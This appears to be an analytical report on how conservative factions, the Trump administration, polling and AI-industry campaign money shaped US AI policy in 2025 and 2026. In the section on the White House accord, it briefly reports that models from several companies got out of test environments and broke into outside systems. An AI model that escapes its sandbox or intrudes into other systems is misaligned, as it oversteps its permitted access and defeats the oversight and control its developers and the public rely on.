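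Think tanks have also tried to mediate. The Foundation for American Innovation is optimistic about AI, but *The American Conservative* credits much of the think tank's influence to its ability to talk to every faction. The foundation's *The Right Needs a Tech Philosophy* (2025) seriously considers the views of the writer Paul Kingsnorth, who sees progressivism and accelerationism as two forms of one ideology that tears down every limit in pursuit of a utopia that never arrives. If Kingsnorth is right, Reno is asking conservatives to ally with another form of the ideology they oppose.

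The American Enterprise Institute, better known for defending free markets, set up a Council on AI Ethics in 2026 and filled it mostly with social conservatives. The council chose to discuss human meaning rather than regulation or job losses. Compact's *AI and the Crisis of 'Classical Liberalism'* takes this choice as a sign of how far business and religious conservatives have drifted apart. It also quotes Dean Ball, who is intrigued as a classical liberal by the idea that AI might one day do much of the state's work, but afraid of it as a conservative.

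### Conti against Pethokoukis

The most direct exchange began in July 2026, when Gregory Conti argued in Compact that conservatives should reject AI, including the chatbots people already use. James Pethokoukis answered him on 11 August in *Yes, conservatives can support advanced AI* (Pethokoukis, 2026).

Conti argues that AI differs from earlier machines like the steam engine, which did particular jobs better, because AI companies want to outdo people at nearly everything. If they succeed, he thinks they will destroy the capitalism they claim to defend. Under capitalism most people live on market wages, and a population living on government payments would be closer to what nineteenth-century socialists promised. He quotes David Hume, who thought that rules of property would lose their purpose in a world of "profuse abundance".

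Conti also objects to what AI is already doing. He says professors can no longer set essays, so students lose the best way of learning to think. He argues that chatbots push everyone towards the same average opinions while giving each person separate entertainment, leaving people "more alike than ever, but also more alone". He asks readers to imagine finding a dead grandmother's letters and learning that a chatbot might have written them. He also objects to the pace of change. A family can renovate a house over decades and still feel at home in it, he argues, but not if someone burns it down and builds another overnight.

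Pethokoukis, summarising his reply in Faster, Please!, says he "couldn't disagree more". He argues that people still prize art that humans make, that schools can solve the cheating problem, and that AI tutoring is "wildly underrated". He adds that human effort has kept its value through 250 years of new technology, and that economists who consider scenarios of rapid AI progress still expect decades of plentiful work for people. He thinks Conti, like many technologists, underestimates the practical obstacles to sudden change. He also rejects Conti's idea of conservatism, again citing Reagan.

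Pethokoukis has the stronger argument on timing, because Conti's argument about capitalism depends on machines that make nearly all human labour worthless, and nobody knows when or whether they will arrive. But Pethokoukis can't settle the matter by citing 250 years of history, because Conti claims that AI is the exception. On art, Pethokoukis's evidence partly supports Conti, since people who value human work lose something when they can't tell whether a human made it.

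Conti's argument is weakest where he says that conservatives who doubt regulators should prefer "rejection, not regulatory fiddling". A ban would still require someone to define the human-like AI that he wants to keep out of civil society, find the people using it and punish them. He cites government restrictions on human cloning as a precedent, but cloning requires a specialised laboratory, whereas anyone can run a small chatbot on a laptop. Stopping a handful of companies from training the largest models would be far more practical.

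### What could they bargain over?

In many of these disputes, the two sides can bargain because each can get part of what it wants, as the table shows. The proposed deals are illustrations, and neither side has agreed to them.

| Dispute | A possible deal | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Owners pay for new power supplies and compensate the town | Some towns would still refuse |
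| Children and chatbots | Age checks, and liability for harm to minors | How much privacy adults should give up |
| Lost jobs | Wage insurance, and slower automation in a few trades | Whether people will have useful work in the long run |
| Dangerous models | Government tests and a narrow power to block a release | Who controls the testers |
| AI writing and art | Labels for machine-made work | Whether such work should exist at all |
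| Superintelligence | Delay until developers can prove it is safe | Whether anyone should ever build it |

The first two should be the easiest, because the harms are visible and the remedies would hardly slow frontier research. Jobs are harder, because Hawley and Ehrett want people to have work that matters as well as an income. Money can replace a lost wage, but a job that an employer keeps only because the law requires it may not give someone work that matters.

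Even an easy bargain needs trust, and the accelerationists damaged it in 2025 by trying to block state AI laws without offering federal rules in exchange, which Barthold thought went too far. They also have less need of a deal, because companies keep building if Congress does nothing, so delay helps them and hurts the sceptics. In a June 2026 speech, Hawley told Republicans to choose between being "the party of the boardroom" and "the party of the covenant", according to *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala* (Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2026). That choice may rouse his supporters, but it makes compromise sound like betrayal.

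The sceptics disagree about superintelligence. Those who mainly fear losing control of it could accept it if developers proved that it was safe. Allen could not accept even a safe one, because he objects to making a god at all and would regard an obedient one as an idol.

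## How did their ideas shape federal AI policy in 2025 and 2026?

David Sacks got his first chance to turn accelerationist ideas into policy when Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. As White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, Sacks was a special government employee, a status that limits people to 130 days of government work a year but lets them keep a private job. According to *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026), he helped build Trump's agenda around moving fast, removing regulatory barriers, and treating China rather than catastrophe as the main threat. The administration mostly followed this approach for about fifteen months, until an American company built a model that alarmed Trump's officials.

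### The end of Biden's order

Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 AI order on his first day (Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, 2026). The Commerce Department had never finished the rule that would have made the order's safety reports on the largest models routine. Most of the order gave work to federal agencies, on subjects such as privacy, discrimination by algorithms and lost jobs. The AI law database AGORA, in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, classes the order as applying mainly to the government rather than the private sector. Revoking it therefore freed companies from fewer obligations than one would expect from the argument over it.

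Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had wanted Biden's executive order on AI repealed, and Trump had promised to repeal it in his platform. But on January 20, 2025, he cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda in one document, so he would probably have repealed this one without any help from Silicon Valley.

Three days later Trump signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The order made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and required officials to find and undo anything they had done under Biden's order that hindered that goal. It also gave Sacks, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the national security adviser 180 days to write a plan.

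The Trump administration kept some of what Biden's had set up to oversee AI, including the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department office created to test frontier models. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety," but it continued to test models.

### Vance in Paris

Vice-President JD Vance gave the best-known statement of the new policy on 11 February 2025, at an international AI summit in Paris. The first summit in the series, held in Britain in 2023, had been about safety. Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". He warned European governments that too much regulation could kill the industry. He also made Andreessen's argument about bootleggers, saying that when a huge established company asks for safety rules,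 officials should ask whether the rules would serve the public or the company.

The speech signaled to other governments that they could no longer count on the United States to help write international safety rules, although it changed no law. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration, which about 60 countries, including China, had endorsed.

Vance also promised that AI would help American workers rather than replace them. He returned to this in March at a conference held by Andreessen's firm, a16z, and described himself as a member of both tribes, the techno-optimists and the populists. He argued that cheap foreign labour had hurt both, because companies that can hire cheaply put off investing in better machines. Economists have found some cases where scarce labour encouraged invention. But the argument poses a problem for populists, because a company that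 can't find cheap workers may buy a machine instead of hiring anyone.

### The Senate votes 99 to 1

Only Congress could bar states outright from regulating AI, and the House voted to do so in May 2025. Republicans had put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into their huge tax and spending bill, which passed 215 to 214. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who voted for the bill, later said she had not known about the ban and would have voted no if she had.

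In the Senate, Ted Cruz turned the ban into a condition on federal money to fit the rules for budget bills. States that wanted a share of a new $500 million fund would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. Sacks, a16z and several of the largest technology companies supported this. Seventeen Republican governors, most state attorneys general and Steve Bannon opposed it.

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions. A day later she abandoned the deal and moved to strike the whole provision. Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

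The margin exaggerates the opposition to the ban. Its supporters knew they had lost once Blackburn withdrew her support, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. The vote is better evidence that senators did not want to be seen defending the ban than that 99 of them wanted each state to write its own AI rules. Even so, it was the accelerationists' worst defeat of the year, and members of the president's own party led the revolt.

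### The Action Plan

Sacks and his colleagues published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. Trump presented it at an event that the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, helped organise.

Much of Trump's AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, is what accelerationists had asked for. It directs agencies to look for regulations that hold AI back, to speed up permits for data centres and power lines, and to encourage "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. It also revives, in a milder form, the limits on state AI laws that the Senate had just rejected, by telling agencies to consider a state's AI rules before giving it AI funding. Trump signed three orders the same day. One dealt with permits, another promoted exports of American AI, and the third told agencies to buy only language models free of what it called ideological bias, such as "woke" ideas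 about diversity. The third order seems inconsistent with wanting the government to leave AI alone, although it covers only what agencies buy.

Other parts of the plan, including its research on controlling AI and its national security tests, came closer to what safety advocates wanted. It describes the inner workings of frontier systems as "poorly understood" and assigns the testing to CAISI. Federally funded laboratories would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their customers, which would make it harder to build a virus from mail-order parts. Zvi Mowshowitz, who wants much stricter rules, titled his review *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*.

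The plan made recommendations and did not require AI companies to do anything about safety. But unlike Andreessen, it plainly did not dismiss the danger as imaginary.

### The December order

Supporters of preemption tried again in November 2025, when House Republican leaders looked for a way to attach it to the annual defence bill. They failed, and Trump did what he could without Congress. On 11 December, with Sacks and Cruz beside him, he signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order works indirectly:

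- The Justice Department sets up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
- The Commerce Department lists the state laws it finds most burdensome, and states on the list can lose some federal broadband money.
- Two regulators, the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, look for ways in which federal rules might override state ones.
- Sacks and Kratsios draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state AI laws.

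The bill was to exempt some state laws, including child safety laws, which addressed one of the objections that had led to the ban's defeat in July. But the exemptions applied only to the bill, so the Justice Department could still sue over a child safety law.

The lawsuits also had a legal weakness. When courts block a state law, it is usually because the law conflicts with a federal statute, and Congress had not passed a statute on AI. The government could still argue that a state law interferes with trade between states, but in 2023 the Supreme Court let California keep a pork law that put most of its costs on farmers in other states.

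The bill also moved slowly. The White House's 2026 framework would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, but in July it was still only a proposal. The order gave states a reason to hesitate before regulating AI, but it could not set the single national rule the industry wanted.

### Mythos

In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to release it to the public. It shared Mythos with the government and, through a program called Project Glasswing, with a few technology companies and financial institutions whose software much of the internet relies on.

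The US government regarded Mythos, a model built by an American company, as a security risk. This was a problem for Sacks's premise, because accelerationists had mostly treated dangerous AI as a fantasy or as something China might build. Building the next model faster would not make hospitals or banks harder to attack.

Officials responded quickly. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from innovation without guardrails. The White House also began considering a formal review of frontier models before release.

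*Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes disagreements among Trump's advisers about how far to go. Kevin Hassett, his chief economic adviser, suggested a system like the one the Food and Drug Administration uses to approve new medicines. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, rebuked him on social media, writing that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". The Commerce Department wanted to keep its lead role in testing models, but the intelligence agencies also wanted the job, and they had classified information about threats that CAISI's experts might not see. Meanwhile, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was running much of the response to Mythos.

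The government was already controlling one model without any formal system. Press reports said the White House had blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos. Kahn calls this "a kind of ad hoc licensing process", and points out that OpenAI widened access to GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable, without the same scrutiny. Accelerationists had warned for years that officials would use safety to decide which companies could sell what, and the administration of a president they had helped to elect was now doing this to Anthropic, the company they liked least.

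### One order, two versions

The first version of the review was ready by the third week of May. Under it, companies could voluntarily give their most advanced models to national security agencies for testing up to 90 days before release. Officials had spent weeks negotiating the wording, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support.

Sacks had stepped down as AI czar in late March but still attended official briefings on the order that week. According to the reports Kahn cites, he indicated that he would not oppose it. On 21 May, when executives were already travelling to Washington for the signing, he called Trump to object that the scheme would amount to licensing. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg reportedly called as well, though Musk denies influencing the decision. Trump postponed the order the same day, telling reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over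 China. White House staff who thought Sacks supported the order were "blindsided", CGTN reported.

Trump signed a weaker version twelve days later, on 2 June, under the title *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, called it the second Trump administration's most comprehensive action on AI governance so far. Like the May draft, the order set up a way for the government to examine advanced models before their release.

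The signed order also deals with the flaws such models find. Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) explains that the Treasury must form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with companies that volunteer. Its members would search for flaws in important software, confirm which are real, and decide which to repair first. Agencies must also help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools to defend themselves. These measures resemble Vitalik Buterin's defensive acceleration more than anything Sacks or Andreessen had proposed, although nothing suggests the drafters got the idea from him.

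Both versions left testing voluntary, so neither gave officials a formal power to stop a release. The main concession was a shorter review. Basu reports that Trump weakened the 90-day plan after Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was far too long in frontier AI. That complaint was reasonable, given how short America's lead over China is. But the rewrite did not resolve Sacks's other objection, that a later president could make the tests compulsory, which applies just as much to a short review as to a long one.

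According to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI published its own blueprint that same week calling for more federal rules on frontier AI, and Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had a bipartisan draft in circulation.

### A rulebook that only some companies could read

The order left open how the testing would work. On 4 August the White House went over a framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish the document, so only a select group of companies would know the details. Nolan (2026) found in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI developers were unhappy about this.

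The government may have good reason to keep some tests secret, since a published test for dangerous hacking skills could help people who want to build those skills into a model or train a model to hide them. But companies need to know when to submit a model and what happens if it does badly. Postrel's dynamists want predictable rules that apply to everyone, and a16z's *Little Tech Agenda* complained about officials who favour big companies over start-ups. A confidential framework shared with the largest developers conflicts with both positions, and it came about partly because the accelerationists had resisted putting clearer rules into law.

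### Coxon, the "hoax" and the AI Force

In early September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, while judging current models low-risk, as the Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81* (September 2026). A resignation does not prove that the worry behind it is correct, but these warnings came from people who had worked on the technology, and they soon became the main subject of argument in Washington.

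Sacks and his *All-In* co-hosts spent much of their next episode arguing that the reaction was an organised campaign. Trump took up the idea on 14 September in a series of posts, calling the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" and likening them to the Russia investigation and his impeachments. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The same day, Nvidia's Jensen Huang interrupted a live interview at the *All-In* conference to take a call from Trump, who told the crowd over the speaker that fears of an AI takeover were a "hoax".

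In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) argues that Trump had been an accelerationist from the start but now took the matter more personally, seeing the AI boom as his own achievement and the warnings as an attempt to take it from him. The argument for acceleration had also changed. Jezos and bayeslord distrust anyone who claims to be clever enough to steer a complex society, whereas Trump was presenting himself as that person.

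Calling the danger a hoax also made it harder to discuss. Basu reports that some people at the AI companies fear any warning about catastrophe will come to sound like opposition to Trump. If that happens, Republicans who worry about AI will have a reason to keep quiet, regardless of the evidence.

On 19 September Trump promised an "AI Force" and said he would not allow a slowdown, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force," says he won't allow slowdown*. He modelled the idea on the Space Force, the military branch he created in his first term. People involved told Curi (2026) that the announcement surprised Trump's advisers, as reported in *Trump wants an "AI Force" to fight "doomers"*. Trump wrote that the force would "cherish" the technology and deal with harms through existing criminal law. He also invited "High I.Q." people to apply to be the new AI czar.

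### The White House accord

Ten days later Trump had the heads of the industry to lunch. On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its terms. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls watch what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and afterwards. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
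2. A separate team inside the company checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The clause on hacking was clearly a response to disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that their models had gotten out of test environments. The text says it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but it creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution.

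Public companies handle their accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. The model is sensible, but the law requires financial audits, shareholders can read the results, and executives can go to prison for lying. Under the accord, the outside auditor's reports go to the company's own board, and a company that ignores them risks only embarrassment. The accord's second layer also depends on executives listening to internal safety warnings. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed such warnings months before its models began breaking into outside systems.

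Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start". In one way the accord returned to the voluntary promises that AI companies made to the Biden White House in July 2023. Accelerationists treated those promises as the first step towards control, but Sacks welcomed similar ones under Trump.

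On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Federal documents must now use the term for all AI, including spam filters, and not only for the systems that researchers call superintelligent. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that he also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

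### The new czar

The czar's role in effect went to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the agency that regulates the stock market. On 4 October Trump named him to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force that reports to Trump and Wiles. Its members include Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds that Vance and Bessent are also members.

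The force is much smaller than the comparison with the Space Force suggested. It is a committee of officials who already had other jobs. Trump told it to coordinate the federal effort to stay ahead in AI, and to consult consumers and religious organisations as well as AI companies.

Curi had listed five likely candidates for czar in September. Kupor was a16z's first employee, Sriram Krishnan had also worked there, and Chamath Palihapitiya is one of Sacks's co-hosts. Trump passed over all five for a lawyer from outside that circle, although Kupor and Michael got seats on the force. One reason may have been that federal law bars officials from working on matters in which they have a financial interest, which is a problem for anyone with a large portfolio of AI companies.

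### After the November elections

The Democrats won both the House and the Senate on 3 November 2026 and will control Congress from January 2027. They plan to introduce many bills on AI and data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). The outgoing Republican Congress had mostly promoted AI and declined to restrict it.

Trump had said before the vote that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. On the morning after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 members of the House. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so with those numbers they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. They would also need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills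 require in the Senate. Hashim still judged strong AI legislation much more likely than before.

Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees the veto as an opening for compromise. He argues that a bill has to be light enough for Trump to sign, which could produce rules that address the main worries without hurting innovation. But advocates of stricter rules have other options. Congress can attach AI provisions to a spending or defence bill that Trump needs, as supporters of preemption tried to do in 2025. As Franzen (2026) points out in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, the new majority can also investigate the administration and block its nominees, neither of which requires Trump's signature.

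In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN. Clayton said officials had investigated, and the administration insists that the outages were not linked. Giella (2026) reports in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that the outages still added to worries that the spread of AI could leave institutions open to cyberattacks or much larger outages. Fears about AI agents going rogue also renewed calls for stricter oversight and for "kill switches" that could shut down an AI system. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI wants the next Congress to pass an AI Kill Switch Act and an AI Incident Reporting Act, and hopes both parties will support them.

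The states that accelerationists failed to preempt may also resist. According to Hashim, Goldman Sachs warned investors after the election that temporary bans on data centres could affect about 45 percent of planned American capacity. No federal safety rule had threatened to slow the industry nearly as much.

### How much did the accelerationists cause?

The events of 21 May are the best evidence that accelerationists changed a federal decision. Officials had finished the order and two leading AI companies had accepted it, but Trump dropped it on the day Sacks called. Trump signed a version of it within two weeks, so the calls briefly delayed the order and shortened the review but did not restore the policy of 2025.

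Sacks remained influential after he left his job. He co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, whose members include Andreessen, Zuckerberg and David Friedberg, another *All-In* host. Krishnan carried on Sacks's work inside the White House. Kush Desai, a White House spokesman, told Basu that Trump listens to a variety of experts and that his openness to technology leaders was a major reason America's lead had widened. Independent estimates of the gap with China do not show that the lead has widened.

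Access to Trump does not prove influence over him, because he had his own reasons to want much of what Sacks wanted. *I am the Hoax Buster* lists several: a race that America is winning, huge construction projects, a rising stock market, and experts who tell him no. He also had an economic reason. Basu (2026), in *Trump, Big AI go all-in together*, cites an analysis finding that the largest cloud companies have spent nearly $1 trillion more on AI since 2024 than AI has brought in. A president whose economy depends on that spending would fear a slowdown even without accelerationist influence.

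The table sets the accelerationists' gains and losses beside other motives for the same decisions.

| Decision | What accelerationists won or lost | Other likely motives |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal of Biden's order, January 2025 | Won: no federal reporting duty | Trump was cancelling Biden's orders wholesale |
| Senate vote, July 2025 | Lost: states kept their powers | Child safety, musicians, states' rights |
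| Action Plan, July 2025 | Mostly won, but it included safety testing | Rivalry with China, jobs in construction |
| Preemption order, December 2025 | Half won: lawsuits, but no federal law | Most large businesses prefer one rule to fifty |
| Limits on Mythos, spring 2026 | Lost: officials decided who could use a model | Fear of cyberattacks, hostility to Anthropic |
| Testing order, June 2026 | Half won: weaker, but still a review before release | Fear of losing time to China |
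| White House accord, September 2026 | Won: companies police themselves | An election five weeks away |

Self-interest may also have influenced Sacks's advice. In November 2025 the *New York Times* reported that he and his firm still held hundreds of investments in companies with ties to AI while he was shaping policy. Sacks denied any conflict, and he had taken steps to divest some holdings, including stakes in large AI companies. The remaining investments meant that he stood to gain if the government followed his advice, whether or not it was good for the country. They don't show that he was insincere, since he held the same views before he had the job.

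Cases where accelerationists wanted something that Trump did not are a better test of their influence. In September 2025 he put a $100,000 fee on new applications for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners, although a16z had asked for more high-skilled immigration. His 2025 budget proposal would have cut the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's basic computer science, by more than half. The Pentagon cut off Anthropic's models even though officials describe AI development as a race. Accelerationists had more success when Trump was already inclined to agree with them, and then they mostly affected the details and timing of policy.

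## Do right-wing voters want fast AI, and did the industry's money win elections?

Most Republican voters seem to want more government control over AI than the investors who advise Trump do. On 22 May 2026, the day after Trump postponed his order on testing AI models, the Future of Life Institute released a poll of Republican voters. Kahn reported in Fortune that 79 percent wanted the government to test models for safety before release, and 87 percent wanted it to be able to block models that threatened national security. The institute campaigns on the danger AI poses to humanity, so it had a reason to ask questions that would produce large majorities. Kahn's article doesn't give the sample size or the full wording of the questions.

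The question behind the 87 percent figure assumed that the model was a threat, and few people would want a company to release such a model. This makes the high figure less surprising, even though blocking a model is more drastic than testing one. In a real dispute, the company would deny that its model was dangerous, and the poll is weak evidence about whom Republican voters would believe.

### How much the wording matters

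Some questions are even more one-sided. Between 5 and 9 March 2026, the polling firm OnMessage Strategies asked voters to choose between a candidate who protects minors and one who wants no restrictions on AI. The Daily Signal (2026) reported that 77 percent preferred the first. Hardly any politician would claim to want no restrictions. Even Trump, in his order against state AI laws, asked for a bill that would spare child safety laws, so the question can't distinguish David Sacks's supporters from Josh Hawley's.

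Questions that mention a tradeoff are more informative. In spring 2025 Gallup asked more than 3,000 adults whether the government should keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, or develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules, including 79 percent of Republicans and 88 percent of Democrats, and 9 percent chose speed. Gallup ran the survey with a think tank that wants America to beat China in technology, so its partner had no obvious reason to want this result.

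Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* that, in a September 2026 poll, 60 percent of the electorate wanted to slow AI development to make it safe, "even if that means China gets ahead of us", which is the cost accelerationists most often warn about. That figure covers voters of all parties, and Republicans may have been less willing to accept the trade. People may also be more willing to give up the lead in a survey than they would be if China actually took it.

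Republicans' support for testing may depend partly on who does the testing. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that about half of each party felt more concerned than excited about AI. But 54 percent of Republicans had at least some trust in the United States to regulate it well, against 36 percent of Democrats, probably because a Republican was president. In May 2026 "the government" meant Trump's government, so a Republican who told a pollster then that it should test AI models might answer differently under a Democrat.

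Trump voters are about as likely as Harris voters to hold the most extreme fear about AI. In a Politico poll published on 16 September 2026, 17 percent of each group called it almost certain that AI "will destroy humanity", and 63 percent of all respondents saw at least a moderate risk of it. Trump had called such fears a hoax two days before publication, so many people had probably answered before they heard him. Some of the 17 percent may have been expressing general gloom rather than a forecast, since few of them can have been living as though they expected extinction.

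Voters can also worry about AI without basing their vote on it. Hashim and colleagues cite the pollster David Shor, who found that AI ranked 22nd among the issues voters considered most important. A Republican who wants AI models tested can easily vote for a candidate who opposes testing if they agree on immigration.

Republicans in close races seem to have read the polls the same way. Susan Collins, a senator from Maine, called for a balance between AI's promise and its risks. Mike Rogers, the Senate candidate in Michigan, said that "we must slow down development of AI". In Colorado, a committee that took money from Trump's political operation attacked a Democrat for supporting data centres. These actions are better evidence than another survey in one respect, because the people who took them had something to lose if they misjudged the voters.

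### Who paid for the campaigns

Accelerationists could also try to influence Congress by paying for campaigns. Several groups with very different aims spent money on AI in the 2026 midterms, and news reports often add their spending together. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) separates most of these groups.

| Group | Main backers | Aim | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | One light federal rulebook that overrides state laws | Won safe seats, lost three competitive races |
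| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive and some of its researchers | Stronger safeguards | Most of its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI workers, teachers' and professors' unions | Make the industry's money a liability | All five of its targets lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic campaigners and donors | Defeat opponents of AI regulation | All six of its targets lost |
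| Alliance for a Better Future | Social conservative and family-policy groups | Protect children and workers from AI | Lost Senate races in Maine, Michigan, Iowa and Kansas |

Leading the Future started in August 2025 and copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's network. Its lead committee passes money to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. A related nonprofit, Build American AI, runs policy ads and does not have to name its donors.

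Four people gave almost all of the lead committee's money. According to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), the committee had raised $75.5 million by the end of March, including $25 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz and $12.5 million each from the Brockmans. Greg Brockman is an odd donor, since he later proposed limits on superintelligence.

The network is less Republican than its donors' politics might suggest. Citation Needed calculated that by mid-2026 the network had spent $9.3 million supporting Republicans, $7.2 million supporting Democrats, $8 million opposing Democrats and nothing opposing Republicans.

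### Checking the totals

Leading the Future said it and its affiliates, including nonprofits, raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, NOTUS reported. Super PAC filings for that period show only $50.8 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Money raised by nonprofits could explain much of the gap, because those filings do not include it. Some of the $125 million may also have been pledged but not yet paid. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave a second $12.5 million in February 2026, after the period ended.

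Estimates of the network's spending on candidates also differ. Gage puts it at $27.9 million up to 6 November, while Citation Needed counts $37.6 million. Both start from Federal Election Commission filings, but trackers collect the data at different times and may group committees differently. Neither figure is final, because the committees' first full reports after the election were due on 3 December.

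In May the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, alleged in a complaint to the commission that American Mission and Think Big had paid for goods and services through shell companies to hide how they were spending their money (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026). If the allegation is true, the totals in their filings could be accurate and still reveal little about where the money went.

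By Gage's count, the groups that wanted stronger rules spent $44.4 million and the industry side spent $27.9 million, so accelerationists did not have a spending advantage when they lost. Much of the other side's money also came from the AI industry. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the Public First committees. But Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using its money on elections, so that gift should not be added to the sums spent on candidates.

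### Safe seats and one expensive primary

Leading the Future began well in March, when the three Republicans it backed in House primaries, two in Texas and one in North Carolina, all won. According to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026), the results all but guaranteed three new allies in Congress because the seats leaned Republican.

The money probably did not decide those primaries. In Texas, Chris Gober and Jessica Steinmann each won more than half the vote and avoided a run-off, so Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* concludes that their races were never close. American Mission had spent about $748,000 on Gober and $511,000 on Steinmann. The third winner, Laurie Buckhout, won her North Carolina primary by about five points but lost in November to the Democrat Don Davis.

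The network's biggest fight was over a Democratic primary in New York in June, where it spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for frontier models. Public First spent about $15 million to help him, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

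Leading the Future defeated the candidate it attacked, but the winner, Lasher, was not an ally. The defeat might still have frightened other legislators, which is how Fairshake built its reputation. But politicians could also conclude from Lasher's victory that supporting AI rules is safe as long as someone else is the main target. Fortune (2026) judged after the primary that AI companies had got very little in return for their spending across 35 elections.

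They then became much more careful. Sledge found that by 29 October, AI super PACs on all sides had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. He attributes this to public anger about data centres and jobs. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. In October even Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

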